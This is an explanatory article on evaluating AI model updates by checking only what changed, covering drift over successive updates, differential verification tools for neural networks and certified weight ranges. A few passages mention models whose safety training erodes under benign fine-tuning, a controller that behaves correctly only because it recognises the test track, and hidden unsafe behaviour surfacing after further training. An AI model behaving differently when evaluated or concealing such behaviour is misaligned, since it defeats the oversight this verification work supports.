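# Checking only what changed between AI model versions: what it can and cannot establish

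## What it means to check only the change

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs the program on huge amounts of text, compares its outputs with the wanted ones and adjusts the weights slightly after each comparison. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, describes the usual routine after training, in which the developer freezes the weights, evaluates the model and releases it, and nothing users type afterwards changes the weights. Each frozen set of weights is one version of the model, and an evaluation of that version holds until the next version replaces it.

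That can happen soon after a release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Fifteen days later, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which gives safety results for an update to both models. The updated models kept the same names.

In a comparison of two versions, the base model is the earlier one, though researchers often reserve the term for a model fresh from its first round of training. An update is any change that turns one version into the next. The most common kind is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer may also edit some weights directly or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

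A developer or regulator who has to approve a new model version can assess it from scratch or run a difference check, which compares it with an earlier version and looks only at what changed. For example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that month, compares the new version's safety results with those of the 15 August version.

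### Why not start afresh each time

The most obvious reason to check only what changed is that repeating a full evaluation seems wasteful when most of the model is the same as it was last month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that better models now come out more often. It calls for evaluations that can keep up, plus deeper periodic checks to confirm that the quick ones work.

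Programmers reached a similar view about ordinary software some time ago, and for a better reason than saving effort. Proving a program correct requires a written description of exactly what it should do, but proving that two versions behave alike does not, because the old version serves as the description. *Regression verification* (Godlin and Strichman, 2013) gives this as one reason why comparing close versions may be easier in practice than proving one of them correct, though no method can settle every case of either problem. Another is that the comparison splits naturally into smaller parts. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and Hawblitzel, 2013) proposed writing "relative specifications", which are requirements stated over two versions of a program at once. The argument for comparing versions is stronger for a chatbot than for a sorting routine, since nobody has a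 complete written account of how a chatbot should answer everything people ask it.

Besides saving effort, a good difference check can find things that a full battery of standard tests would miss. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations test only for what their designers thought of, and so miss unexpected shifts between revisions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares checking the differences to code review, in which programmers read only the lines that changed. The method it presents compares the internal activity of two models with no prior list of behaviours to look for. Among other things, it picked out a mechanism in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. The method also raised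 more false alarms than its rivals in a synthetic test, but the two researchers think this drawback is worth accepting in a safety audit.

### From a relative claim to an absolute one

A difference check directly yields a relative claim, which compares two versions. For example, OpenAI reported that after its October 2025 update, the new version gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. An absolute claim concerns one version by itself, for instance that fewer than 1% of its responses fall short. The relative claim doesn't determine whether the absolute one is true. If 10% of the old version's responses fell short, a 65% cut leaves 3.5%; if 1% did, it leaves 0.35%. A new version can also be no worse than the old one when both are bad.

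Showing that a new version meets a requirement by checking only the change also takes a premise about the base model. Suppose the requirement is that some quantity stay under a limit, and the base model meets it. The margin is how far the quantity is below the limit, and so how much it can rise before the model fails the requirement. If the update changes the quantity by less than the base model's margin, the new version meets the requirement too.

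For example, a controller might be a small neural network that reads sensors and outputs one number, such as a steering command, that must stay below 1.0. The base model's output is at most 0.8 on every permitted input, which leaves a margin of 0.2. If an update changes the output by at most 0.1 on any of those inputs, the new version's output is at most 0.9. We can establish this without analysing the new version from scratch.

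The conclusion is an absolute claim that depends on one absolute premise (the 0.8) and one relative premise (the 0.1). Both premises must hold for the same quantity over the same inputs. Tools such as *ReluDiff* (2020) can prove the relative premise for small networks, but such a proof does not establish the 0.8.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, ask whether a proof that a self-driving car's old network keeps its outputs in a safe set can be used to show that the tuned network does too. They also treat the case where the network stays the same and the range of inputs grows, and their numerical example shows the role of the margin. The safe outputs run from −10 to 10, and a proof shows that the network's outputs lie between 1 and 8. The new inputs lie at most 0.02 outside the old range. The output can change by at most 100 times any change in the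 input, so it can move by at most 2. The outputs therefore lie between −1 and 10, which is still safe but leaves no margin at the upper limit.

For models that choose among options rather than output a number, the margin is the gap in probability between the leading option and the runner-up. According to *ZeroMAG* (2026), if an update moves every option's probability by less than half the margin, the same option wins. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the margin is 0.30, so shifts below 0.15 can't change the choice, because the leader stays above 0.45 and the runner-up below it. This condition guarantees only agreement with the earlier model, as *ZeroMAG* notes, so an update that meets it also preserves the earlier model's wrong choices.

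AI developers seldom express safety margins as numbers for the risks that worry them most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that the company has treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. The company also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold, and a later update is an obvious candidate. But without a numerical margin, it is hard to calculate how much of it an update has used up.

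### When one update follows another

Now suppose the controller is updated three times in a row, and the reviewer accepts an update if it moves the output by at most 0.1 from the version currently in use. All three updates pass. The output is at most 0.9 after the first update, 1.0 after the second, and 1.1 after the third. The argument already fails at the second update, because a ceiling of 1.0 doesn't show that the output stays below 1.0.

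The controller may still never put out 1.1, because the three updates may have acted on different inputs or partly cancelled. But the reviewer can no longer guarantee this, and the separate records of the three approvals would not show that the guarantee is gone. Bounds on successive changes add up. If each update can move the output by up to d, then n updates can move it by up to n times d, and no margin is left once that total reaches the original margin. A large total change built up from updates that were each small enough to pass is called drift. It is a practical worry wherever a regulator approves a product one modification at a time, as with medical software.

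Much therefore depends on the reference model, the version with which a reviewer compares the new one. If the rule had required every version to stay within 0.1 of the original controller, any version that passed would have been at or below 0.9, however many versions came before it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, defines its measure of change between consecutive versions. Oxford AIGI instead suggests "drift bounds", which would keep a model within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators examined and trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. The drawback of a fixed reference is that wanted improvements use up the allowance just as unwanted changes do, so someone must eventually assess a newer version in full and make that the reference. A reviewer could also keep comparing each new version with the one before it, but add up the changes and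 stop when the total reaches 0.2.

Cheng and Yan's method avoids the sum. Their proof for the old network records, for each layer, a range that the layer's output cannot leave. The new network passes if each layer, given any input within the range recorded before it, produces an output within the range recorded after it, and if the last layer's output stays within the safe limits. The ranges can stay the same when the network changes, so nothing accumulates. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale lane-following car, with four networks each tuned from the one before. Checking a changed network took 4% to 38% as long as a full proof, counting only the slowest part of the check because the parts can run in parallel. They had to leave out the network's image-processing layers, which the proof tools of the time could not handle. If a new network leaves the recorded ranges in its early layers, there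 may be nothing to reuse and the whole proof has to be done again.

### Data, weights and behaviour

The controller example compared the behaviour of two versions, meaning their outputs on the same inputs. A reviewer may instead have something else to compare, such as the fine-tuning data or the two sets of weights. A small change in behaviour, data or weights does not necessarily mean a small change in the others.

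Training data are the easiest to inspect. But even a seemingly small and harmless update, such as a thousand examples of customer service, changes weights that the whole model shares. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) stresses that such a change can alter behaviour anywhere, including on matters far from the task. It cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training.

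A reviewer who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that does this layer by layer and extracts the directions in which the update acts most strongly. Another method averages the difference between the two models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model processes text. Both methods give useful clues to what an update did. The overall distance between the two sets of weights is a poor clue, because two changes of equal size can have quite different effects depending on their direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) observes that fine-tuned models generally remain very close to their originals in weights, including models whose behaviour has plainly changed.

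A limit on how much the weights change can be turned into a limit on how much the output changes, but the resulting limit is very loose. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves one such result for networks with weights between −1 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. The output can change by at most the largest change in any single weight, multiplied by the number of layers of weights and then by the width plus one of the input layer and of each hidden layer. For a controller with four inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the factor is 3 × 5 × 101 × 101, or 153,015. If no weight moves by more than 0.001, the output is guaranteed to move by no more than about 153, which is useless against a margin of 0.2. To guarantee a shift of at most 0.1, no weight could move by more than about 0.00000065. The true shift will usually be far smaller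 than the limit, but the size of the weight change alone cannot show that.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a large change in the weights can leave the outputs unchanged. *ElliCE* (2026) proves that, in a common type of network, multiplying the weights going into a hidden layer by ten and dividing those coming out by ten leaves every output exactly the same. Reordering the hidden units has no effect on the outputs either, as *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) points out. Something similar happens in ordinary training. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 models trained on the same problem in number theory and found that pairs of models agreed on 99.2% of test cases on average, although their weights differed widely.

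That leaves behaviour, which is what people usually care about in the end. *RADE* sorts a system's responses into types, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human, and defines the change between versions t and t+1 as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the probability that a request x gets a different type of response from the new version than from the old. The measure is simple and easy to estimate on a stored set of requests. It is also blind to a change in what an answer contains, provided both versions answer, which is why *RADE* pairs it with separate scoring of correctness.

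A more serious limit is that any such estimate covers only a sample. If 3,000 requests turn up no changed responses, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, assuming the test requests resemble the ones users send. On a service handling 100 million requests a day, that would be 100,000 changed responses a day. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore asks that a finding of "no change" come with a figure for how large a change the test could have missed. The controller's 0.1, by contrast, was a bound over every permitted input, and nobody has such a bound for a large language model's behaviour in open conversation.

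Stored memory, access to tools and the surrounding workflow can also alter a system's behaviour while its weights stay the same, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns. A comparison of weights would then find no difference.

### What can go wrong

Even when the comparison is sound, any conclusion about the new version depends on an absolute claim about the base model. If the base has a fault that its own evaluation missed, a new version with the same fault will show no difference from it. Differences can also accumulate over successive updates. Adding them up is simple, but someone has to keep the record, often across years and changes of staff.

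The remaining doubt concerns the mechanism, the internal computation or reason that produces a behaviour. Suppose the old controller slows the car because it detects an obstacle, and the new one slows it because it recognises the test track. The two behave identically on the test track. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that changes from fine-tuning may not be apparent in a model's outputs but can show up in the scores it assigns to possible next words before choosing one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that two models can give the same output on every possible input and still respond quite differently to the same further training, so that only one stays safe after the next update.

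## Proving that two neural networks give nearly the same output

In the controller example, the reviewer needed to know that an update changes the output by at most 0.1 on every permitted input. For small networks, a computer can prove such bounds. The method comes from ordinary software, where any edit to a working program might also change its output in unwanted ways.

Regression verification, the method of Godlin and Strichman, tries to prove that two versions of a program give the same output whenever they get the same input and both finish running. It pairs each function in the old program with its counterpart in the new one and checks the pairs, starting with functions that call no others. Once it proves that a pair agrees, it can treat both as the same unknown function and ignore how they work inside. The old program serves as the specification, so the proof doesn't establish that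 the old program was correct. If both versions of a payroll program underpay everyone by 1%, they still agree. The proof also doesn't rule out that one version never finishes on some inputs.

Lahiri and colleagues check a weaker property, since most edits are supposed to change what a program does. Programs often contain assertions, conditions that must hold at a certain point, such as an index lying inside a list. Their relative check looks for an input on which the old version meets its assertions and the new version breaks one. If no such input exists, the edit introduced no new violations. The new version may still break an assertion on inputs where the old one did. The check also misses any mistake that no assertion describes.

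An update to a neural network usually shifts nearly every output a little, so there is no point in asking for exact agreement. The useful question is whether the outputs stay close. For an old network f, a new network f′ and a region X of inputs, the aim is to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X,

where ε (epsilon) is a tolerance that the reviewer picks. Researchers call this epsilon equivalence.

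### Tracking the difference through the layers

Several tools can already bound the output of a single network, but running one on each version and subtracting the results works very badly. *ReluDiff* tested two such tools, ReluVal and DeepPoly, on a pair of identical networks. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly can't prove the two equal however long it runs. ReluDiff's own tool proved it in less than a second.

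Bounding each network's output separately ignores that both receive the same input, so the resulting bound on their difference can be much too wide. If one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1, their outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2. Subtracting one range from the other gives −4.1 to 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

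A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the remedy. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use one with two inputs, u and v, that each lie between 0 and 1:

a = ReLU(u + v), b = ReLU(u − v), output = a + b.

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If an update raises one weight from 1 to 1.1, b becomes ReLU(1.1u − v).

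We can first bound each network separately. In the old network, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. In the new one, b can reach 1.1, so the output can reach 3.1. Subtracting the two output ranges shows only that the update lowered the output by at most 3 or raised it by at most 3.1.

ReluDiff instead pairs every neuron with its counterpart and carries forward an interval for their difference, as well as each neuron's own range. Nothing has changed at a, so the difference is 0. At b, the difference before ReLU is 0.1u, which lies between 0 and 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a difference or flips its sign, so the difference stays in that range after ReLU, as does the difference in the output. This range is exact, because the input u = 1, v = 0 does raise the output by 0.1.

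In a larger network, the same step happens at every connection between two layers. The difference that a connection passes on has two parts:

(new weight × difference so far) + (change in weight × old value).

The tool adds these up over all the connections into a neuron and then applies ReLU. Over the region in question, each neuron of the pair may be always on (its input stays positive), always off, or either depending on the input, which makes nine cases for the pair. If both are always on, the difference stays the same, and if both are always off, it becomes 0. Where a neuron can be either, the tool can often compute only an interval somewhat wider than the true range, and the excess width grows through later layers.

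When the final interval is too wide, ReluDiff first tests some actual inputs to see whether any breaks the tolerance. If none does, it splits the input region and starts again on each part. To see why splitting helps, suppose the update also lowers the weight from a to the output from 1 to 0.9. The second part of the formula now contributes −0.1 times a, which lies between −0.2 and 0, so the output difference lies between −0.2 and 0.1. The upper end is too high, since no input raises the output at all. This happens because the bound is computed from the rise at b and the fall at a separately, although a large u causes both. Cutting the range of u at 0.5 brings the upper end down to 0.05 in each half, and cutting it into ten strips brings it down to 0.01.

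Enough cuts can make the result as precise as desired, but each round can double the number of pieces, so the choice of which input to cut matters. ReluVal picks the input with the most influence on the output, which makes sense for one network. ReluDiff estimates how much each input's influence differs between the two networks, multiplies that difference by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. An input that strongly affects both networks is a poor choice if the update did not change its influence.

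A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout isn't evidence that the networks differ.

### What the tools have managed to prove

The tests in *ReluDiff* used 49 networks. Forty-five came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and the rest read handwritten digits or recognised a person's activity from a phone's motion sensors. The update shortened each weight from a 32-bit to a 16-bit number. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements within a limit of 30 minutes each, and neither of the older tools proved more than 413. On one group of 42 aircraft networks, it needed less than 50 seconds in total, while ReluVal needed more than six hours. It did much worse on the largest digit network, where it proved only 22 of 100 statements when every pixel could change by up to three shades of grey out of 255.

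Later the same year, *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) removed much of the slack that builds up at ReLU. When a neuron might be on or off, ReluDiff often replaces a formula in the inputs with two fixed numbers. NeuroDiff instead uses sloping bounds that still depend on the inputs. It also represents some of the uncertain differences with new variables, so that they can partly cancel in later layers. In an example with four hidden neurons, bounding each network separately put the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, ReluDiff put it between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff put it between −1.65 and 1.18.

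NeuroDiff made stricter tolerances practical. The aircraft networks' scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, so ReluDiff's tolerance of 0.05 allowed a shift of up to 5% of that range in either direction. At a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 41 of the 45 statements in the largest group, while an improved ReluDiff proved 15. On the largest digit network, with 24 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 statements and the improved ReluDiff proved one.

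Shortening the weights is about the mildest update there is, though. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) tested changes closer to those developers make to large models. They removed 21% or 51% of the weights of digit-recognition networks and then trained the networks further. Their tool, VeryDiff, proved epsilon equivalence in 484 of 3,200 tasks and found counterexamples in 310, leaving about three quarters undecided after two minutes each. With difference tracking switched off, the same tool produced only 106 proofs and 154 counterexamples.

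VeryDiff replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities vary together. On networks with some neurons removed, Teuber and colleagues report 169 aircraft proofs against NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit proofs against 410. Tracking differences still helps when using zonotopes. For two identical copies of the two-neuron network above, Athavale and colleagues show that subtracting separate zonotopes gives a difference between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0. The advantage of tracking shrinks as the two sets of weights move apart, and VeryDiff gained less on networks with four hidden layers than on networks with two. Both findings suggest that the method would help less on a heavily fine-tuned model with dozens of layers.

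Some of the newest work applies the method to a single network. Athavale and colleagues run one network on two slightly different inputs and bound the difference, to prove that a small disturbance can't turn one confident answer into another. The earlier tool for this problem handled 15 ReLU neurons, and theirs handles a layer of 500 or six layers of 50. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also compares two runs of one network, neuron by neuron. Such proofs support absolute claims, so techniques invented for comparing versions may also help to establish what a reviewer needs to know about the base model. *MUC-G4* (2025) instead reuses parts of the old network's proof, which works better after rounding the weights than after removing neurons.

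*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) aims to prove that the outputs stay within ε on at least a chosen share of the input region, instead of requiring this for every input. Epsilon equivalence fails if there is a single bad input, however rare. Two compressed networks may therefore both fail the test when one exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%, and a reviewer would want to know which is which. SimCert also handles deleted neurons by replacing each one with a dummy that always outputs zero. The paper claims that earlier tools could not do this, which seems too strong, since Paulsen and Wang had already noted that setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero has the same effect.

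The guaranteed share can be far below the true one. In a one-input example, Li and colleagues raise it from 13.9% to 23.6% by using a sharper inequality, but simple arithmetic on the same bounds gives about 78%, though such arithmetic gets harder with hundreds of inputs. A more basic problem is that the share is measured by volume of the input region, or under some assumed distribution over it. If real inputs cluster in the 0.5% where the bound fails, the guarantee is of little use. Both the bound and the share also weaken over a series of updates. Ten updates that each stay within ε on 99% of inputs guarantee only that the total change is within 10ε on 90% of them.

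### Close scores or the same answer

Many networks choose among classes, such as the ten digits, by giving each class a score and picking the one with the highest. Users mostly care about which class is picked. Two networks have top-class equivalence ("Top-1 equivalence" in the literature) if they pick the same class for every input in the region.

A guarantee that two networks' scores are close does not imply that they choose the same class, or vice versa. If the old scores for two classes are 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of 0.02 in each can reverse their order. Multiplying every score by ten changes the scores tenfold but never changes the choice. In tests by Teuber and colleagues, the two checks sometimes gave different results for the same pair of networks.

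A limit on how far each score can move also guarantees the same top class when the old network's lead is large enough. The half-the-margin rule in *ZeroMAG* works for scores as well as for probabilities. If no score moves by more than ε, the gap between the leader and a rival shrinks by at most 2ε, so a class that led by more than 2ε keeps its lead. With ε = 0.1, a lead of 0.15 is too small, because scores of 3.00 and 2.85 could become 2.90 and 2.95.

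*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the argument to extend proofs about a simplified network to the original. If removing parts of a network changes no output by more than τ, then a proof about the smaller network, which is easier to obtain, also holds for the original up to a margin of 2τ.

Top-class equivalence is especially useful when a model is updated many times, because it carries over from one version to the next. If version 2 always picks the same class as version 1, and version 3 always picks the same class as version 2, then version 3 always picks the same class as version 1. The same reasoning extends to version 100. The epsilon bound gets looser with each update, because the allowed changes add up, as they did for the controller. A chain of top-class proofs holds only for inputs that every proof covers. If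 the first proof covers inputs from 0 to 1 and the second covers inputs from 0.5 to 2, together they link version 3 to version 1 only between 0.5 and 1.

Top-class equivalence is rarely true over a large region, because the region usually contains inputs on which two classes are almost tied, and nearly any update will change which class ranks first on some of them. Tracking differences doesn't help to prove it. In two sets of tests by Teuber and colleagues, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases of top-class equivalence with the tracking on than with it off (885 against 895, and 1,401 against 1,433). They attribute this to the method, not to their program. A bound on how far the scores move is useful only if the old network's top class had some lead, and top-class equivalence also covers inputs where the lead was practically zero.

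### Asking for agreement only where the old network was confident

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker guarantee. The new network must pick the same class as the old one wherever the old one's confidence was at least some threshold δ, such as 90%. This excludes inputs where the old network was nearly tied between classes, so the reviewer can cover a much larger region.

Confidence here comes from softmax, a standard formula that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1. Each share is proportional to e raised to the power of the score. If the leading class has a share of at least δ, any rival has at most 1 − δ, so the ratio between the two is at least δ/(1 − δ). Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a lead in the scores:

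lead ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At 90% confidence the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the 2ε argument, the predicted class then cannot change if the update moves no score by more than 1.09. At 99% the lead is at least 4.6, and the scores can move by more than twice as much. At 50% the formula guarantees no lead, so near-ties are a problem again. VeryDiff checks each pair of classes separately rather than using a single ε for all scores. It searches for an input on which the old network puts the first class ahead by the required lead and the new network scores the second class higher.

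Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that sort particle collisions, a task from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the hardware has to decide extremely fast. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained briefly. Across 1,600 combinations of network, region and threshold, VeryDiff proved agreement in 77, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, did so in 18. In 1,427 cases, VeryDiff found an input on which the old network was confident and the new one disagreed. VeryDiff was right to reject these cases, and some of the cut-down networks had fallen from about 75% accuracy to below 40%.

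Only the old network has to be confident for the check to apply. This suits the mathematics, and Teuber and colleagues defend it because the old network is the one people already trust. But a new network can pass the check even if it becomes very confident on inputs where the old one was unsure. And if the old network was confidently wrong, the new one has to repeat the mistake to pass.

The restriction also means that the guarantee does not carry over from one update to the next. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and version 1 classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence. Version 2 passes the check because it also picks dog, though with only 55% confidence. Version 3 picks cat, and it passes too, because the check against version 2 ignores inputs on which version 2 was below 90%. The answer has now changed on a picture that version 1 classified with high confidence. A reviewer can prevent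 this by comparing every new version with version 1.

### Where the proof stops

A successful proof covers every input in the stated region, including those nobody thought to test, which no amount of sampling can do. It guarantees nothing outside that region, and many of the regions are tiny. Most of the digit proofs cover small changes to one of 100 test images, so a new handwritten 7 may well lie outside all of them. Teuber and colleagues doubt that such small regions are meaningful, which is one reason they wanted a guarantee for larger ones.

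Like any difference check, the proof also misses errors that both networks share, such as advice to turn towards the other plane. It may not hold when the networks run on a real computer, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Teuber and colleagues warn that none of the available tools for comparing networks comes with a principled argument that its proofs still hold despite this rounding. ReluDiff rounds its own bounds outwards to be safe, but that doesn't account for rounding in the networks themselves. This matters particularly for ReluDiff's results, because the update in its tests was itself a change in how precisely the computer stores numbers.

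The largest network in the published tests of ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff had 4,096 hidden neurons and about 4 million weights, compared with roughly 20 billion weights in GPT-OSS-20B.

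## Certifying a range of weights within which any update is safe

The tools in the previous section can prove things about an update only once it is finished. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the proof in advance. They start from a trained model and a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy at recognising hate speech. They then compute a range for each weight so that the model meets the requirement with any combination of values within those ranges. A developer can then retrain the model on any data and by any method, provided every weight stays within its range.

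We can think of each setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of this space that contains the current model and in which every point meets the requirement:

average of φ(w, x, y) ≤ δ for every w in T.

Here φ measures how badly the model with weights w does on an input x whose correct answer is y, and the average is over the inputs the model is expected to receive. To require 90% accuracy, φ can be set to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ to 0.1. The proof establishes an absolute claim about every model in the region, so the reviewer only has to check that an updated model's weights lie inside it.

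Bakman and colleagues showed that testing a single version of a model can't establish that every update within a range of weights is safe, and that larger models have more capacity for hidden bad behaviour that a harmless update brings out.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a controller multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂. An input of 1 must give an output between 0.6 and 1.0. At present w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.8, so the output is 0.8.

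If each weight may move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the smallest possible output is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the largest is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Every setting in this square meets the requirement. A slightly larger square would fail, because moving both weights up by 0.12 gives 1.12 × 0.92, or about 1.03. A long, thin rectangle also works, with w₁ moving by up to 0.2 and w₂ by up to 0.03. Which shape is better depends on what the next update needs to change.

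The training program keeps an update inside the region by projecting it. For a square or rectangle, this means moving any weight outside its range back to the nearest permitted value. If a training step proposes weights of 1.05 and 0.97, the output would be about 1.02. Projection moves the second weight back to 0.9, and the output becomes 0.945. Projection also blocks harmless updates. Weights of 1.3 and 0.7 would give an acceptable output of 0.91, but projection still cuts the first weight to 1.1.

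This solves the problem of successive updates for a fixed requirement. The controller in the first section lost its guarantee at the second update because the permitted changes added up. Here the limits on the weights stay fixed, so any later version still gives an output between 0.63 and 0.99, provided its weights are in the square. The reviewer doesn't need to know how many updates came before it or what they changed.

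If a useful update lies outside the square, the developer can compute a new region around a newer model. This does not reintroduce drift as long as the new proof uses the original requirement, not just closeness to the latest version.

### Finding the region in a larger network

Finding the largest possible region exactly is intractable for a real network, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region with a simple shape, usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

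To find out what a given box guarantees, the program runs examples through the network with ranges in place of single numbers. Multiplying a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 by a value between 2 and 3, for example, gives a result between 1.8 and 3.3. The program applies ReLU to both ends of a range. At the last layer, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score for the correct class is higher than the highest score for every other class, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, on the examples tested, for every model in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

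The program then tries to make the box as large as possible while keeping the guaranteed accuracy from falling below a required minimum. It alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the limits to maximise the box's size minus a penalty for missing the minimum, and the second raises the penalty if the box misses the minimum or lowers it if the box meets it. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so the search uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead. The search can stop at a box that slightly misses the minimum, so the program checks the finished box against actual accuracy.

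In a test on handwritten digits, the boxes that left the most room for learning a new task appeared early in the search and were not the largest. Later, the program seemed to enlarge the boxes by widening the limits of weights that hardly mattered, while the important ones stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search, each with its own certificate, and project an update onto the nearest one or the one that works best on the current data.

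### More requirements leave less room

A model that learns several tasks in turn may have to meet a requirement for each. Its weights must then lie in the intersection of the regions for those requirements. Suppose the two-weight controller learns a second task and its weights are now 1.1 and 0.7. The region for the new requirement runs from 1.0 to 1.2 for the first weight and from 0.65 to 0.75 for the second. The old square ran from 0.9 to 1.1 and from 0.7 to 0.9, so the intersection runs from 1.0 to 1.1 and from 0.7 to 0.75. Any model in the intersection meets both requirements, but its area is only an eighth of the original square's, which leaves much less room to change the weights for the next task.

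*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of keeping weights in such boxes. Its method, InterContiNet, makes each task's box fit inside the previous one. It uses boxes partly because finding the intersection of regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. The intersection of boxes can be found by comparing their limits for each weight.

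InterContiNet first trains the weights for a task, then fixes them and shrinks the box around them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one run on pictures of clothing, the model got 95.3% on its first task and the fraction was 95%, so its accuracy on that task was guaranteed to stay at or above about 90.5% (0.95 × 95.3%), however many tasks followed. With the fraction at 5%, the guarantee was almost worthless, yet accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. The actual drop in accuracy can therefore be much smaller than the worst case, but a reviewer can't count on that.

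Wołczyk and colleagues also trained a network with about 480,000 weights on the ten handwritten digits in five pairs, one after another. They compared InterContiNet with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which discourages changes in the old model's outputs. Neither EWC nor LwF gives a guarantee. The table shows average accuracy over all five pairs after training on the last pair.

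| What the network must do | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF | Trained on all digits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, knowing the pair | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Tell odd from even, not knowing the pair | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
| Identify any of the ten digits | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 98.5% |

Most of the accuracy lost in the harder settings comes from learning the digits in sequence, since the methods without guarantees lose it too. InterContiNet compared less favourably on small colour photographs, averaging 72.6% against LwF's 93.0% when the network was given the pair of classes to choose from. It also doesn't work with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales values using running statistics, because nobody can predict how those statistics will change.

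### From digits to language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a box separately from training, so their method can start from a model someone else has trained. On the digit tasks, they used a small network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one ordinary layer. Average accuracy was competitive with EWC and LwF, and InterContiNet's boxes were much more likely to collapse than theirs. Their method took 43 seconds on average to learn two tasks, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

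The guarantee could still leave a model very little room to learn a new task. In the ten-digit setting, a model confined to a plain box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a small sample of that task beforehand to choose the 82.5% of weights that seemed to matter least for it and froze them, leaving more of the permitted change for the other weights. Without the advance sample, the best result was 39%. A developer who roughly knows the purpose of the next update can therefore get a much more useful region.

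Storing old examples also helps, because the program can use them to compute a new box around the current weights that still covers the earlier tasks. With 15,000 stored examples, the method did better in the ten-digit setting than A-GEM, an established method that also relies on stored examples.

For colour photographs, the researchers used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, and after the first task they updated only the classifier at its end. Their method was consistently more accurate than the competing methods at telling animals from vehicles, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy those methods reached without a guarantee.

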